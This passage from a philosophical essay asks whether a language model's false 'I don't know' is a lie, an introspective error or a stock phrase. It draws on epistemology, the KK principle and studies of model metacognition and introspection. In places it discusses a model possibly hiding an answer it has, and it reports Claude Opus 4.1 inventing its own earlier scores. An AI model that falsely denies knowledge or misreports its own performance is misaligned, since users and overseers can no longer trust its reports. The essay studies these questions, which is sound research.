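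The obvious reply is that Magoo would make his mistake by sight, which is how he forms his actual belief, whereas the woman would have made hers by hearsay. Das and Salow discuss a similar view, on which the source of the premise also matters. They reject it on the grounds that any other source of knowledge would have served as well, so the source is irrelevant to why the inferred belief is true. They also admit that a critic may refuse to treat reasoning about one's own knowledge like deduction. The argument gives the KK principle a plausible defence, but Magoo's possible mistake is still uncomfortably close to his actual judgment.

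Das and Salow exempt two kinds of case from the principle. In the first, someone can dial a friend's number but can't bring the digits to mind in any other way. She knows the number in a sense, but she can't use it in reasoning, so she can't apply the rule to it. In the second, someone loses confidence when the question of knowledge comes up. For example, a man remembers that Germany won the 2014 World Cup, but when he wonders whether he really knows it, he begins to doubt his memory and no longer feels able to say that Germany won.

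Jean would probably be exempt as well. He gives "1603" as a guess and doesn't reason from it, so he can't use it as a premise to conclude that he knows the date. So even if Das and Salow are right, a person like Jean can deny in good faith that he knows the answer.

Greco offers another defence of the KK principle in *Could KK Be OK?*, arguing that it holds within any one context but can fail across contexts. A man may count as knowing an author's name by the relaxed standard of a pub quiz, but not by the standard of a court case about copyright. If he says "I don't know" in court, his claim may be true by the court's standard. A researcher who later tests him by the quiz standard would wrongly call it false.

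### How does a speaker know that he doesn't know?

The philosopher Mellor asked how a speaker knows that he does not know. The transparency rule doesn't explain this, because it starts from an answer, and a person who says "I don't know" usually has none.

The natural counterpart would be "if no answer comes to mind, believe that you don't know", but this is more like the doorbell rule. A person can be right that nothing comes to mind and wrong to conclude that she doesn't know, as Kate is in her last minute. The rule works well for questions a person would answer at once, such as when her birthday is, but badly under pressure or for things learned long ago. So even if it were easy to know that one knows, a claim of *ignorance* would rest on weaker evidence.

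People judge whether they know something by more than whether the answer comes to mind. Someone with an author's name on the tip of her tongue feels that she knows it but can't produce it, though she may manage the first letter or the number of syllables. Jean, by contrast, can produce the date but has no sense of knowing it. Evidently, a person can have either the ability to answer or the sense of having an answer without the other.

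Blindsight is a closer parallel to Jean's case. Some people with damage to the part of the brain that first processes vision say they see nothing in one region of their visual field. When an experimenter shows them a light there and insists that they guess where it is, they can often point to it far more accurately than chance. Their reports of seeing nothing are sincere, and they may be surprised to learn how well they did.

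The patient may well be right when he says "I can't see the light", because seeing in the ordinary sense seems to involve visual experience, and he reports none. If either denial is false, it is "I don't know where the light is". Whether it is false again depends on whether information that reliably guides a person's guesses counts as knowledge when he would never rely on it unprompted. Either way, guessing well when told to guess doesn't show that his earlier denial was insincere.

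### Knowledge measured by samples or rankings

Suppose a model counts as knowing who wrote a novel if it names the right author in more than half of its replies. By the same standard, it knows that it knows if it correctly answers "yes" more than half the time when a user asks whether it knows the author. The two prompts are different, so a model could name the right author 80% of the time but say "yes" only 10% of the time.

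A definition based on ranking leaves the same gap. A model might rank George Eliot above every other author and still rank "I don't know" above "I know". On either definition, if the KK principle holds for a model, it does so because of how the model came to work, not because of what knowledge is. The second test is also too easy, since a model that said "yes" about every novel would pass it. To pass, a model should also have to say "no" about novels whose authors it doesn't know.

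Williamson's argument does carry over to such a definition if we apply the margin to the rate of right answers. Suppose trivial changes in a question, such as a missing comma, can move that rate by up to 5 percentage points. A model that names the right author 52% of the time knows who wrote the novel, but its rate could easily have been 47%, and then it wouldn't have known. Even if it believes that it knows, its belief is unsafe. To know that it knows, it needs a rate above 55%, and each further layer of knowing that it knows requires another 5 points.

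The model names the novel's author correctly 80 times out of 100, which, with a margin of 5 points, is far above the range where this argument applies. A margin for error might excuse a false "I don't know" about a question that the model only just gets right, but it doesn't explain the false "I don't know" about the novel.

The argument from transparency is harder to transfer to a language model. A person who applies the rule starts from a belief, and she can usually tell what she believes from what she is guessing. A model's sampled reply contains a name whether the model learned it or is guessing. If the model applied the rule to whatever name it produced, it would conclude that it knew the author in all 100 conversations, including the 20 where it named the wrong one. It would presumably conclude the same about novels it had never encountered. To use the rule properly, it would need a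 way to tell the names it has learned from the ones it is making up.

In the first conversation, the model didn't produce a name. If the name was available only under the later instruction, the model was like the woman who can dial her friend's number but can't recite it, and it had no basis for inferring that it knew the author. If the name was already active and able to influence the reply, the weaker KK principle might apply, in which case the model was in a position to discover that "I don't know" was false.

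### How far the model resembles Jean

In both cases, a speaker denies knowing something and then gives mostly right answers when someone insists, without receiving any hint. But Radford made up Jean's story and tells us that Jean feels as if he is guessing, so we know Jean isn't pretending. We are still trying to find out whether the model thought it knew the author, and its success after the new instruction would look the same if it had been hiding the name. Jean's case shows that a sincere false denial is possible, at least if we agree that he knew the date, but it doesn't show that the model's denial was sincere.

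Their denials also differ in scope. Jean believes he never learned any English history, which would explain why he denies knowing any particular date. The model in the example denies knowing the author of one novel. The cases would be more alike if the model also denied knowing many similar things, perhaps because it had learned to describe itself as bad at literature.

Finally, Jean changes his mind when he learns that his answers were right. The model doesn't get this feedback, because each conversation starts afresh and nobody tells it how it did. Researchers could show it all 100 answers and their marks, then ask again whether it knows who wrote the novel. But if it said yes, it might only be inferring this from the marks. The same is true of Jean, whose new opinion comes from his exam results rather than greater insight into his own mind.

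## Whether models can tell what they know

We can call Jean's mistake introspective because people can usually tell, at least roughly, what they remember. It isn't obvious that models can tell what they know. A model can misjudge its own knowledge only if it has some way of judging it that can go wrong, so a false "I don't know" from a model without one isn't an introspective mistake.

### Three routes to "I don't know"

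Suppose again that a model replies "I don't know" when asked who wrote the novel, although it can name the author. The reply may be an introspective error. It is one in the strict sense only if something in the model's activations normally indicates whether it has an answer, the reply depends on that indicator, and the indicator was too low this time.

The model may instead have inferred its ignorance from outward cues, such as an obscure-looking title or a question about the kind of detail that models tend to get wrong. People do this too. A woman asked for the capital of Burkina Faso may say she doesn't know because she is bad at African capitals, although she would have remembered "Ouagadougou" if she had tried. She is honestly mistaken about herself, but she reached her conclusion by generalising, and a friend who knew her well could have made the same mistake.

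Or the model may have said "I don't know" because the question or the instructions called for it, without checking whether it knew the answer. In that case, the false statement didn't come from misjudging its knowledge.

The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku is hard to classify. It depends on whether the model recognises a name, which is a fact about the model and not just about the wording. But a model that relies on recognition correctly detects whether it recognises the name, then draws a poor conclusion about what it knows. It seems best to count this as inference from a cue, even though the cue is internal. Psychologists treat people similarly. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites research in which people's apparent insight into their own memories came from shallow cues such as familiarity.

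### From calibration to self-knowledge

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in which they trained models to predict their own ability to answer a question. They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". *Do Language Models know what they know?*, a post on the Nous Research forum, describes the method as a linear probe on the model's activations, along with further training of the whole model.

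Like other probes, such a predictor could succeed even if an ordinary model doesn't use the same information when it says "I don't know".

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) also traces work on *calibration* to Kadavath and colleagues. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so that answers it gives with 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Calibration alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge. A model that is right on 70% of questions and assigns 70% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, even though its probabilities don't distinguish the questions it gets right from the ones it gets wrong.

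*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) therefore separates how much a model knows from how well it tracks what it knows. It borrows a ratio from the study of human confidence:

$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

Here $d'$ measures how well the model's answers distinguish right from wrong, and meta-$d'$ measures how much of that ability shows up in its confidence. A meta-$d'$/$d'$ ratio of 1 means the confidence reflects all the information behind the answers. Across 224,000 trials with factual questions, this ratio varied substantially among four small open models, so a model that knows more isn't necessarily better at telling which of its answers are right.

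### The delegation game

Some researchers study animals' self-knowledge by letting an animal skip a trial when it is unsure. Ackerman adapted this method so that he wouldn't have to rely on what models say about themselves.

He first tested each model on 447 science questions and 500 factual ones, in multiple-choice and short-answer form, and recorded which it got right. He then paired the model with an invented teammate and showed it 50 earlier questions and whether the teammate had got each one right. For every new question, the model could answer or pass to the teammate, and its goal was to get the highest score for the team. A model that can tell what it knows should mostly pass on the questions it got wrong in the first test.

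Topic, question length and other visible features could also help a model decide when to pass. Ackerman therefore calculated how closely the decisions matched the earlier results after controlling for such features. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

The highest correlation that remained, across 17 models and four sets of questions, was 0.3, so a model's earlier success explained at most about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation that the visible features did not. Many models did better than chance, but few did so on all four sets. Newer models generally did better than older ones. The newest ones tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, so today's models may well be better.

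A model's earlier success is only a rough measure of its confidence, since it can guess correctly while unsure. For some models, Ackerman could also use the spread of probabilities over the answer options, which is wide when the model is uncertain. The correlation between this spread and passing reached nearly 0.5, which is better evidence that the models' decisions depended on some internal signal of confidence.

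### How often models pass on answers they have

The most relevant figure for claims of ignorance is how often a model passed on a question it had answered correctly. Ackerman reports this rate only in combination with the opposite error, as a single score for over- and underconfidence, but we can estimate it. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same game, gives correlations of up to 0.32 between a model's decision to answer and its earlier success, without controlling for visible features.

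Suppose that a model got a share $a$ of the questions right in the first test and chooses to answer the same share in the game. If the correlation is $r$, the share of its correct questions that it passes on is

$$(1-a)(1-r).$$

The best result in the interim report is a correlation of 0.32. If a model with that correlation got half the questions right, it would still pass on 34% of the questions it had answered correctly, compared with 50% if it passed at random. If it got 30% right, it would pass on 48% of them, compared with 70% at random.

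We shouldn't count all of these as false claims of ignorance. A model with an 80% chance of naming the novel's author should still pass if its teammate is right 90% of the time. The models also changed their earlier answers on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer in the game, so they might have got some of the passed questions wrong on a second attempt.

A model can also judge its chances correctly but answer only when it is very confident. If it rightly puts its chance of naming the author at 80% but answers only above 90%, it has made no introspective error, although "I don't know" may still be false. In the interim report, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed too rarely.

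One of Grok 3's replies in Ackerman's study shows that a model can pass on a question even when it has an answer. Grok 3's teammate had got only 5 of the 50 earlier questions right, but Grok 3 passed on a question about a video-game update, explaining that this would test whether the teammate had specific knowledge. It added that it would have answered "May 16, 2011", the date it had given in the first test with a probability of 74%. Whether or not that date was right, Grok 3 had better odds of answering correctly than its teammate.

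### Cues that point the wrong way

Visible features often predicted passing at least as well as the models' own confidence did. The models also misused these features, since nearly 30% of those that significantly predicted passing were associated with *better* performance. For example, several models passed more often when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on such questions.

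Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes wrote explanations that look like inference from cues. It passed on a question about the exact length of a song, saying it was "unlikely to have" such precise knowledge. It chose to answer another very specific question, citing the teammate's low score. It also made up its own earlier scores, which ranged from 22% to 64%. Ackerman takes these contradictions as a sign that no real internal signal was guiding the model's decisions.

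Two of his side experiments come closer to an ordinary "I don't know". In one, he removed the teammate, so the model could either pass or answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong. Its decisions then depended more on how hard the question looked than they had in the full game. In the other, he asked models how confident they were of getting each question right. In most cases, their stated confidence followed visible cues more closely, and their internal uncertainty less closely, than their decisions in the game did.

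So models seem to have more information about their knowledge than they put into words. The game's main result is modest, and even so it probably overstates how much a model's claim of ignorance depends on introspection. Ackerman didn't analyse such claims directly. When models declined to answer a short-answer question in the first test, usually citing their own ignorance, he excluded the reply rather than treating it as evidence of introspection.

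A more basic worry is that a model could do well in the game without checking what it knows. At the point where it can pass, it can also begin an answer, and if it has a strong answer, it may give it simply because that token is more probable than the one for "pass". Likewise, a reply about *Middlemarch* might begin with "George" rather than "I" only because "George" is more probable. To address this, Ackerman had some models first choose only whether to answer, and showed them the question again if they chose to. Their decisions still generally tracked their uncertainty, but less closely.

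He also tested whether models can anticipate *which* answer they would give. He told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. The best models changed their answers about half as often as a model with perfect foresight would have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, on both sets of questions he analysed in detail, did this in a way that guessing, picking implausible options or adding noise couldn't explain. Models that did well on this test didn't always do well at delegating. A model might therefore sense that it can answer a question even when it has no access to the answer, as people do when a name is on the tip of the tongue.

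### Could surface cues explain the successes?

Singh and colleagues argue that tests of introspection must meet two conditions. The first is *privileged access*, meaning the model's report must depend on something that can't be worked out from the input alone. The second is that the report must come from a representation *of* the model's state, and not just be an effect of that state. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too high. The program might be very accurate, but it wouldn't be monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

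In one kind of test that Singh and colleagues re-examined, a model sees examples labelled according to its own activations and has to predict the labels of new examples. Li Ji-An and colleagues had done this with sentences about moral and immoral acts, labelled by a probe trained to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues scrambled the moral labels before training the probe, so that its labels still depended on the model's activations but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the most common label, so it had probably been classifying the sentences rather than its activations.

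In another version of the test, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models evidence against a fact they knew, for instance evidence that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly the models' activations favoured each city. The models then had to predict whether each strength was low, medium or high. For the true answer, Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 48%. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the input representations of the two names, "France" and "Rome", and it scored 50% and 57% respectively. They suggest that it used how common the names are.

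The comparison shows that a predictor could do this task without access to the model's state, but not that the models did it that way. The comparison also wasn't quite equal, because the models saw 30 examples while the classifier could train on up to 450. Predicting the strength of a belief under contrary evidence is also rather different from saying whether one knows who wrote a novel. Still, the result shows how a test of "I don't know" could go wrong. A model that claims ignorance mostly of obscure novels, and mostly can't name their authors, may seem to be checking its memory when it is only judging the titles.

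Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to Claude models as they ran and asked whether they noticed an injected thought, which they sometimes did. The added pattern didn't appear in the text, so the test meets the first condition. But Singh and colleagues suspected that the models noticed only that something was odd. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and instead used the prompt to tell the model to be obsessed with a concept. Open models often reported an injected thought on these trials too, even when they could choose "the prompt was manipulated" instead.

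*Latent Introspection* (2026) replies that a strange prompt also changes a model's activations, so a model that mixes up the two may have access to its state and be wrong only about the cause. A person can likewise notice that she feels dizzy without knowing whether the cause is hunger or a fever. The reply seems right, and it somewhat weakens the objection. But the second condition remains, and Singh and colleagues hold that no purely behavioural test can meet it.

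### Wrong answers that look like knowledge

Even if a model can read its own activations, they might contain nothing that marks an answer as true. In *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had two small open models complete 12,293 sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They separated errors that drew on the model's knowledge of the subject, such as "Chicago", where Obama lived but wasn't born, from errors that had no connection to the subject, such as "Tokyo".

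To see which parts of the computation mattered, the researchers corrupted the activations at the subject's name, or blocked information from passing from the name to the end of the sentence. Both interventions greatly changed the output when the model was giving a correct answer or making an error like "Chicago", but they had less effect on errors like "Tokyo". The activations at the end of the sentence also largely overlapped between correct answers and "Chicago" errors, while those for "Tokyo" errors formed a separate cluster.

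This result follows partly from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors, by whether each relied on the model's representation of the subject. The paper's title also overstates the result. Errors like "Chicago" made up only 16% of Llama-3-8B's errors and 14% of Mistral-7B's. For the rest, the models' activations differed from those behind correct answers, and a model that could detect the difference could tell when it was likely to be wrong.

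The difficult cases also lead to the opposite of a false "I don't know". If an error resembles knowledge inside the model, the model will claim to know something it doesn't. Cheang and colleagues found that training models to refuse uncertain questions worked on new questions of the "Tokyo" kind but not of the "Chicago" kind.

In their results for the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama-3-8B's completions were errors of the "Tokyo" kind and 1% were of the "Chicago" kind, which leaves about 5% correct. If the model said "I don't know" about every obscure subject, it would therefore be right about 19 times in 20 and falsely claim ignorance the other time. Training could easily teach the model such a rule, because it works so well. The occasional false "I don't know" would then result from a sensible generalisation rather than from a failure of introspection.

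### Where a self-report comes from

The most detailed evidence on how self-reports become accurate comes from training models to have particular preferences. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a version of the open model Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 invented or borrowed characters, including Kafka's Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. Each character had randomly assigned weights for five attributes, such as noise and price, but the model was trained only on the choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it to state the weights.

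Early in training, the model's choices correlated well with the intended weights (0.82), but its stated weights correlated only weakly with its own choices (0.25). Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe the weights. The weights were random, so the model couldn't have guessed them from what people usually like.

Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models, training each pair on one new character. Both models in each pair chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. The researchers measured how much each part of the trained add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but it relied most on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The average similarity between the patterns of contribution for the two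 tasks was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. Other experiments suggested that a model has to store a preference early enough for the parts that produce its reports to use it.

Something similar might happen with facts. If the author's name becomes available only in a late layer, the model might be able to produce it when prompted for a name, but lack it earlier, when judging whether it knows. This is speculation, since preferences instilled over thousands of training steps may work quite differently from a fact about a novel. The inaccurate reporters may also have had no access to the preference and filled in plausible numbers, rather than misreading it.

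Other recent work gives some evidence that models can report on their own states, at least in narrow settings. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changes a model's activations without changing the visible text, and finds that this changes the model's reports. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) notes that across the literature, models' self-knowledge is brittle and depends on the format of the question.

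### Changing the knowledge and keeping the words

The evidence that a false "I don't know" comes from failed self-monitoring is currently weak. Models seem to have some internal signal of whether they can answer, and they make some use of it, so an introspective error is possible. But familiarity, visible difficulty or a high threshold for answering could each produce the same reply, and there is better evidence that these influence models. The models' own explanations don't help much, since those in Ling and colleagues' study nearly always attributed the reply to the problem itself. Nobody seems to have traced a particular false claim of ignorance to a signal that the model misread.

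To show that models can tell what they know, researchers would have to change what a model knows while keeping the question the same. They could start with a novel whose author the model names reliably and ask, "Do you know who wrote it? Answer yes or no," so that the model doesn't reply with the author's name instead. They would then edit the model to remove its knowledge of the author but nothing else about the book, and ask again. They could also teach it the author of a novel it knows only by title, without training it to say anything about what it knows.

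| Change to the model | It reads whether it has the answer | It goes by familiarity | It makes no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the author only | Says "yes" less often | No change | No change |
| Add the author only | Says "yes" more often | No change | No change |
| Make the title more familiar without adding the author | No change | Says "yes" more often | No change |

Teaching a model who wrote a book would probably also make the title more familiar, so the researchers would need a comparison model that is taught some other fact about the same book, such as when it came out. They should also make an unrelated edit of the same size, in case any edit makes the model less likely to answer "yes".

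The experiments that steered recognition signals, described earlier, resemble the third row. They made models refuse questions about things they knew, which fits the familiarity account. Nobody seems to have tested the first two rows for facts. If a model's "yes" did follow the edits, Singh and colleagues could still object that the answer was affecting the report directly, without the model representing its own knowledge. But we could at least rule out that the model was only judging the title.

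This would show that the model has a working gauge of what it knows, but not that the gauge failed in our example. To show that it failed, researchers would have to find the internal signal that the "yes" depends on and measure it in the first conversation. If the signal was low even though the author's name was already available, and raising the signal alone changed "I don't know" to "yes", the model's reply was an introspective error.

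## Whether "I don't know" can be a stock phrase that reports nothing

People often say "I don't know" without considering whether they know. They may be politely declining to answer, expressing hesitation, or speaking out of habit. A model's reply could resemble any of these, and in each case it would not be a lie, but for a different reason.

### The servant at the door

The eighteenth-century English philosopher William Paley held that some falsehoods aren't lies, such as a servant telling a caller that his master is "not at home" when the master is upstairs. He reasoned that the servant deceives nobody, because nobody was relying on the words.

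A servant's "not at home" works as a stock phrase only if the caller knows that households use it to mean "not receiving visitors", and the servant can expect her to know it. She then learns only that she won't see the master today. The phrase is polite because he may really be out, so she can't tell whether he has turned her away. But a visitor from a country without this custom might sit down on the step to wait for his return. She would have been deceived, and a servant who foresaw this would be lying. Nor can the servant claim to be using a stock phrase if a neighbour says the roof is on fire and asks whether the master is *really* out.

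Some uses of "I don't know" are a bit like this. When a client asks why a colleague has been away so long, a receptionist may say "I don't know, I'm afraid", and a tactful client will understand that she won't discuss it. But many clients would believe her. "I couldn't say" is safer, because it needn't mean that she doesn't know.

I doubt that chatbot users understand "I don't know" as a stock phrase, though there seems to be no study of this. Chatbots already have a stock phrase for declining, some version of "I can't help with that". If Paley's servant said "he isn't receiving today" whenever his master wanted privacy, callers would soon take "not at home" literally. Developers also train models to say "I don't know" so that users can tell what a model doesn't know, which works only if users take the words literally.

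Researchers' practice is mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues count "I don't know" and "I can't say" alike, which would make sense if both were polite formulas. But for unanswerable questions, they tell the automatic grader that in a good abstention the assistant recognises that it doesn't know or isn't sure. So they want the words to be about the assistant's knowledge, however users interpret them.

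Researchers could use bets to test how users understand "I don't know". They would show people a question and a chatbot's reply, then pay them for correctly predicting whether the chatbot will name the right author when someone insists. Some people would see "I don't know" and others "I'd rather not say". If those who see "I don't know" are much less willing to bet that the chatbot will name the author, they are treating the phrase as information about what the model knows. The researchers could then reveal that the chatbot had the name all along and ask whether it had told them something false. People who took "I don't know" as a stock phrase would say no, as Paley's callers would.

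### A shrug in words

Someone who answers a question with "I don't know… George Eliot?" isn't contradicting herself, because her "I don't know" only signals hesitation, like an "um" or a shrug. Wittgenstein suggested that a child learns to say "I'm in pain" in place of crying, and expressivists hold that some first-person statements express a state of mind without describing it. If a hesitant "I don't know" works like that, it can't be false, any more than a shrug can. It could still be insincere, like the shrug of a schoolboy who knows the answer but doesn't want to give it in front of his friends.

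This account works better when "I don't know" prefaces a remark than when it answers a question. If someone asks "Do you know who wrote it?" and the speaker says "No, I don't know," she has answered a question of fact, and a friend could object, "That's not true, you told me yesterday." The words can also appear where nobody is hesitating, as in "If I don't know the answer, I'll look it up." Peter Geach raised this kind of objection to expressivism about moral language in the 1960s. Expressivists have replies, but for "I don't know" it seems simpler to say that the sentence always has its ordinary meaning and that people sometimes use it without asserting it.

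A model could use the words this way only if it had something to express. One candidate is the spread of its probabilities over several possible answers. In Ackerman's delegation game, a wider spread was associated with passing, so it works a little like hesitation. This leaves open whether the spread affects what a model says.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) suggests that "I don't know" doesn't track a model's uncertainty, at least in models that have only learned to continue text. The researchers collected 30 samples for each prompt and counted phrases such as "I don't know", "not sure" and "perhaps". GPT-2 XL, an English model from 2019, used them in 2.7% of samples on material like its training text and in 4.7% on unfamiliar material, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper reports that the models found the unfamiliar material harder to predict, so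 they had uncertainty to express. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia, which like other encyclopaedias rarely hedges, used such phrases in at most 0.7% of samples, even while inventing facts about time machines.

The paper's result suggests that learning to predict text isn't enough to make a model voice its uncertainty. But the paper goes too far in concluding that the conventions of the training text *entirely* determine how often a model does so. The models differed in more than their training text, and GPT-2 XL hedged more on unfamiliar material, though not by enough to rule out chance. The models also hadn't had the later training that teaches a chatbot when to say "I don't know".

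### A phrase learned by copying

Everyone learns to say "I don't know" by copying others. A two-year-old may say "dunno" to every question because it makes adults move on, and a few years later she uses the same word to report that she doesn't know. So the fact that a model picked up the phrase from its training text doesn't show that the phrase reports nothing. We need to ask what makes the model produce it now.

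Abstention tuning roughly ties "I don't know" to the kinds of question that the model got wrong during training. The phrase can therefore carry information even if the model never checks whether it has the answer. A car's fuel light also carries information, although the car has no beliefs about its fuel. A false "I don't know" might be a fault rather than a lie, like a fuel light that comes on when the tank is half full.

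Some models chose "Cerulean" almost as often as "Unknown", and Ling and colleagues read this as a sign that those models had learned only the form of abstention. A colour has nothing to do with whether a conclusion follows, so the models seem to take any spare option, as a bored person filling in a survey ticks whichever box lets her skip the question.

The reply that called "Cerulean" a "placeholder for uncertainty" suggests that the model was doing more than repeating a stock phrase. A parrot that has learned to say "I don't know" won't switch to "cerulean" when someone takes the usual words away. A person who lacks the right word, picks a wrong one and explains what she means by it has understood what the right word was for. The models didn't choose the odd word by accident either, since more than 95% of the replies that chose it stated it outright as the answer. Ling and colleagues write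 in an appendix that the model gives the extra option the "functional role" of "Unknown", which sounds more like giving a word a meaning than copying a phrase.

Still, this is a single quoted reply, and what a model writes before answering may not have produced the answer. A speaker can also understand a phrase and use it without checking whether it applies, like an office worker who leaves her "out of office" message on all year. I think the random-word result counts against the idea that the model is repeating a stock word, but the model could still be taking the spare option out of habit whenever a problem gets difficult.

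Offering "Cerulean" on both solvable problems and problems with no answer could help separate these possibilities. Ling and colleagues made that comparison only for "Unknown". If the models chose "Cerulean" mostly where no answer existed, the word would have come to mean something like "undetermined" to them. If they chose it just as often on problems they could solve, they would only be using it to fill the space for an answer. Either way, the result would concern a verdict on a puzzle, which is different from a claim about the model's own knowledge.

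### Do models assert anything?

So far we have assumed that a model can assert things. If it can't, a false "I don't know" isn't a lie on any definition that requires assertion, and it isn't really a false claim either.

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, denies that current AI systems can lie. Rehak argues that a liar has to know the truth and deliberately depart from it, which requires at least an internal state, a motivation and a model of other minds. AI systems have none of these, in Rehak's view, because they are purely formal processes. Their statements can be false, but Rehak thinks complaints should go to the company that runs the system.

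The practical advice seems right, but the argument is too quick. Rehak says that AI systems can't make truthful claims because they output exactly what their design and data dictate. If that were enough to rule out truthful claims, people whose brains and upbringing determine what they say couldn't make them either. It is also hard to maintain that models lack the relevant internal states. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) describes an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found directions in the activations of two Llama models that tracked whether statements were true. Shifting the activations along these directions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is the sort of internal state that Rehak rules out, though it doesn't prove that the models believed anything.

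The philosopher Reto Gubelmann reaches a similar verdict by looking at agency. According to Williams and Bayne, he holds that speech acts require intentions, which models can't form, and that models have no interests of their own. Williams and Bayne illustrate the need for intentions with ants that happen to trace a sentence about the capital of Chad in the sand. The ants haven't said anything, because they weren't trying to. In his paper's title, Gubelmann says that speech acts are beyond language models "for now", which leaves room for later systems.

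*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues from causation instead. Its premises are that language models can't learn or understand causal relations, that understanding other minds is a kind of causal understanding, and that performing a speech act requires understanding other minds. The last premise is the easiest to dispute. Toddlers seem to tell us things before they understand much about other people's minds, and Williams and Bayne cite evidence that adults often talk without thinking about what their listeners believe.

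On the other side, Williams and Bayne give three reasons for taking chatbot assertion seriously. Some chatbots have the function of informing people, because developers trained them and people use them for that purpose. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words. If a chatbot writes a story in which a detective says "I don't know", nobody thinks the chatbot has said that *it* doesn't know. Finally, chatbots behave like speakers who stand by what they say, since they explain and defend their claims and withdraw them when someone shows that the claims were wrong.

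Two well-known compromises don't help much with "I don't know". On the first, a chatbot speaks for somebody else, like a girl whose father sends her to a shop to ask for flour. Williams and Bayne object that there is usually nobody for whom the chatbot is speaking. The word "I" adds to the problem, because a company whose chatbot says "I don't know who wrote it" isn't admitting its own ignorance of literature. On the second, users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who talks. Williams and Bayne reply that this puts chatbots in the same category as calculators. It also leaves unclear what would make the chatbot's claim false, since that depends on what the character knows, and the model's activations are not part of the game.

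Their own proposal is that chatbots are *proto-asserters*. A toddler who says "Zoo!" when asked what she did today is doing something close to asserting, although she only partly understands her words and can't be held to them as an adult can. The abilities behind assertion develop gradually and separately, and chatbots may have some of them in part. This seems the most sensible of the positions, but it doesn't tell us how to judge a particular reply. If a model only partly asserts that it doesn't know, we still need to say which part of asserting matters for lying.

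### Becoming answerable

According to Marsili's *Lying, speech acts, and commitment* (2020), a speaker asserts something if she utters a sentence with that content and thereby becomes committed to it. This commitment has two parts. She is *accountable*, which means that others may criticise her if her claim turns out to be false, unless she has an excuse. She is also *discursively responsible*, which means that she must defend the claim or take it back if someone fairly challenges her. She lies if she makes the assertion insincerely, which for Marsili normally means that she takes herself to believe that the claim is more likely false than true.

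Each part has a simple test. If Peppa says "Emma was drunk last night", we can ask how she knows, and we can blame her if it's false. If she says "I conjecture that Emma was drunk last night", she can dismiss the same question by saying she was only guessing. The table applies both tests to the uses of "I don't know" discussed so far and to Paley's servant.

| What the speaker does | Open to criticism if the words are false? | Must defend or withdraw them? |
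|---|---|---|
| A servant says "not at home" to a caller who knows the custom | No | No |
| Someone hesitates: "I don't know… George Eliot?" | No | No |
| A student ticks "don't know" because wrong answers lose marks | No | No |
| Someone answers a sincere question with "I don't know who wrote it" | Yes | Yes |

This explains why Paley's servant isn't lying. The custom cancels his commitment, so a caller who glimpses the master at the window has no complaint against him. Chatbot users have not agreed to anything similar. Many chat services warn that the assistant can make mistakes, but Marsili's treatment of provisos suggests such a warning would only weaken the commitment. In one of his examples, Jamie says that Mel broke the trophy, then adds that he was rather drunk and shouldn't be relied on. The proviso makes Jamie less answerable, but he has still asserted that Mel did it. An instruction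 to say "I don't know" when uncertain has a larger effect, because a user who wrote it can hardly complain if the model gives that answer when merely unsure.

On this view, a speaker can be answerable for words she never checked. Clara, who answered without looking up from her book, made a false assertion but didn't lie. A model that says "I don't know" out of habit might be in the same position. If so, its stock phrase would be a false assertion that someone ought to answer for, though not a lie. Dan, who can't be bothered to search his memory for the author's name, is lying by Marsili's standard if he takes himself to believe that he probably knows it.

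This is difficult to apply to models because Marsili says that a speaker must meet all the conditions intentionally, which brings back Gubelmann's objection about intentions. We could drop that requirement and say that a speaker is committed whenever listeners are entitled to hold it to its words. But that sets a rather low standard for assertion, since a speaking clock might then assert the time.

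The other difficulty is that a model can't be punished in any way that matters to it. Williams and Bayne discuss an argument by Butlin and Viebahn that a speaker can assert only if others can sanction it. For that, others must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn think that some chatbots may meet the first two conditions, but that current ones fail the third. They compare these chatbots to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report errors. The thermometer responds to the reports, but losing credibility isn't bad for it.

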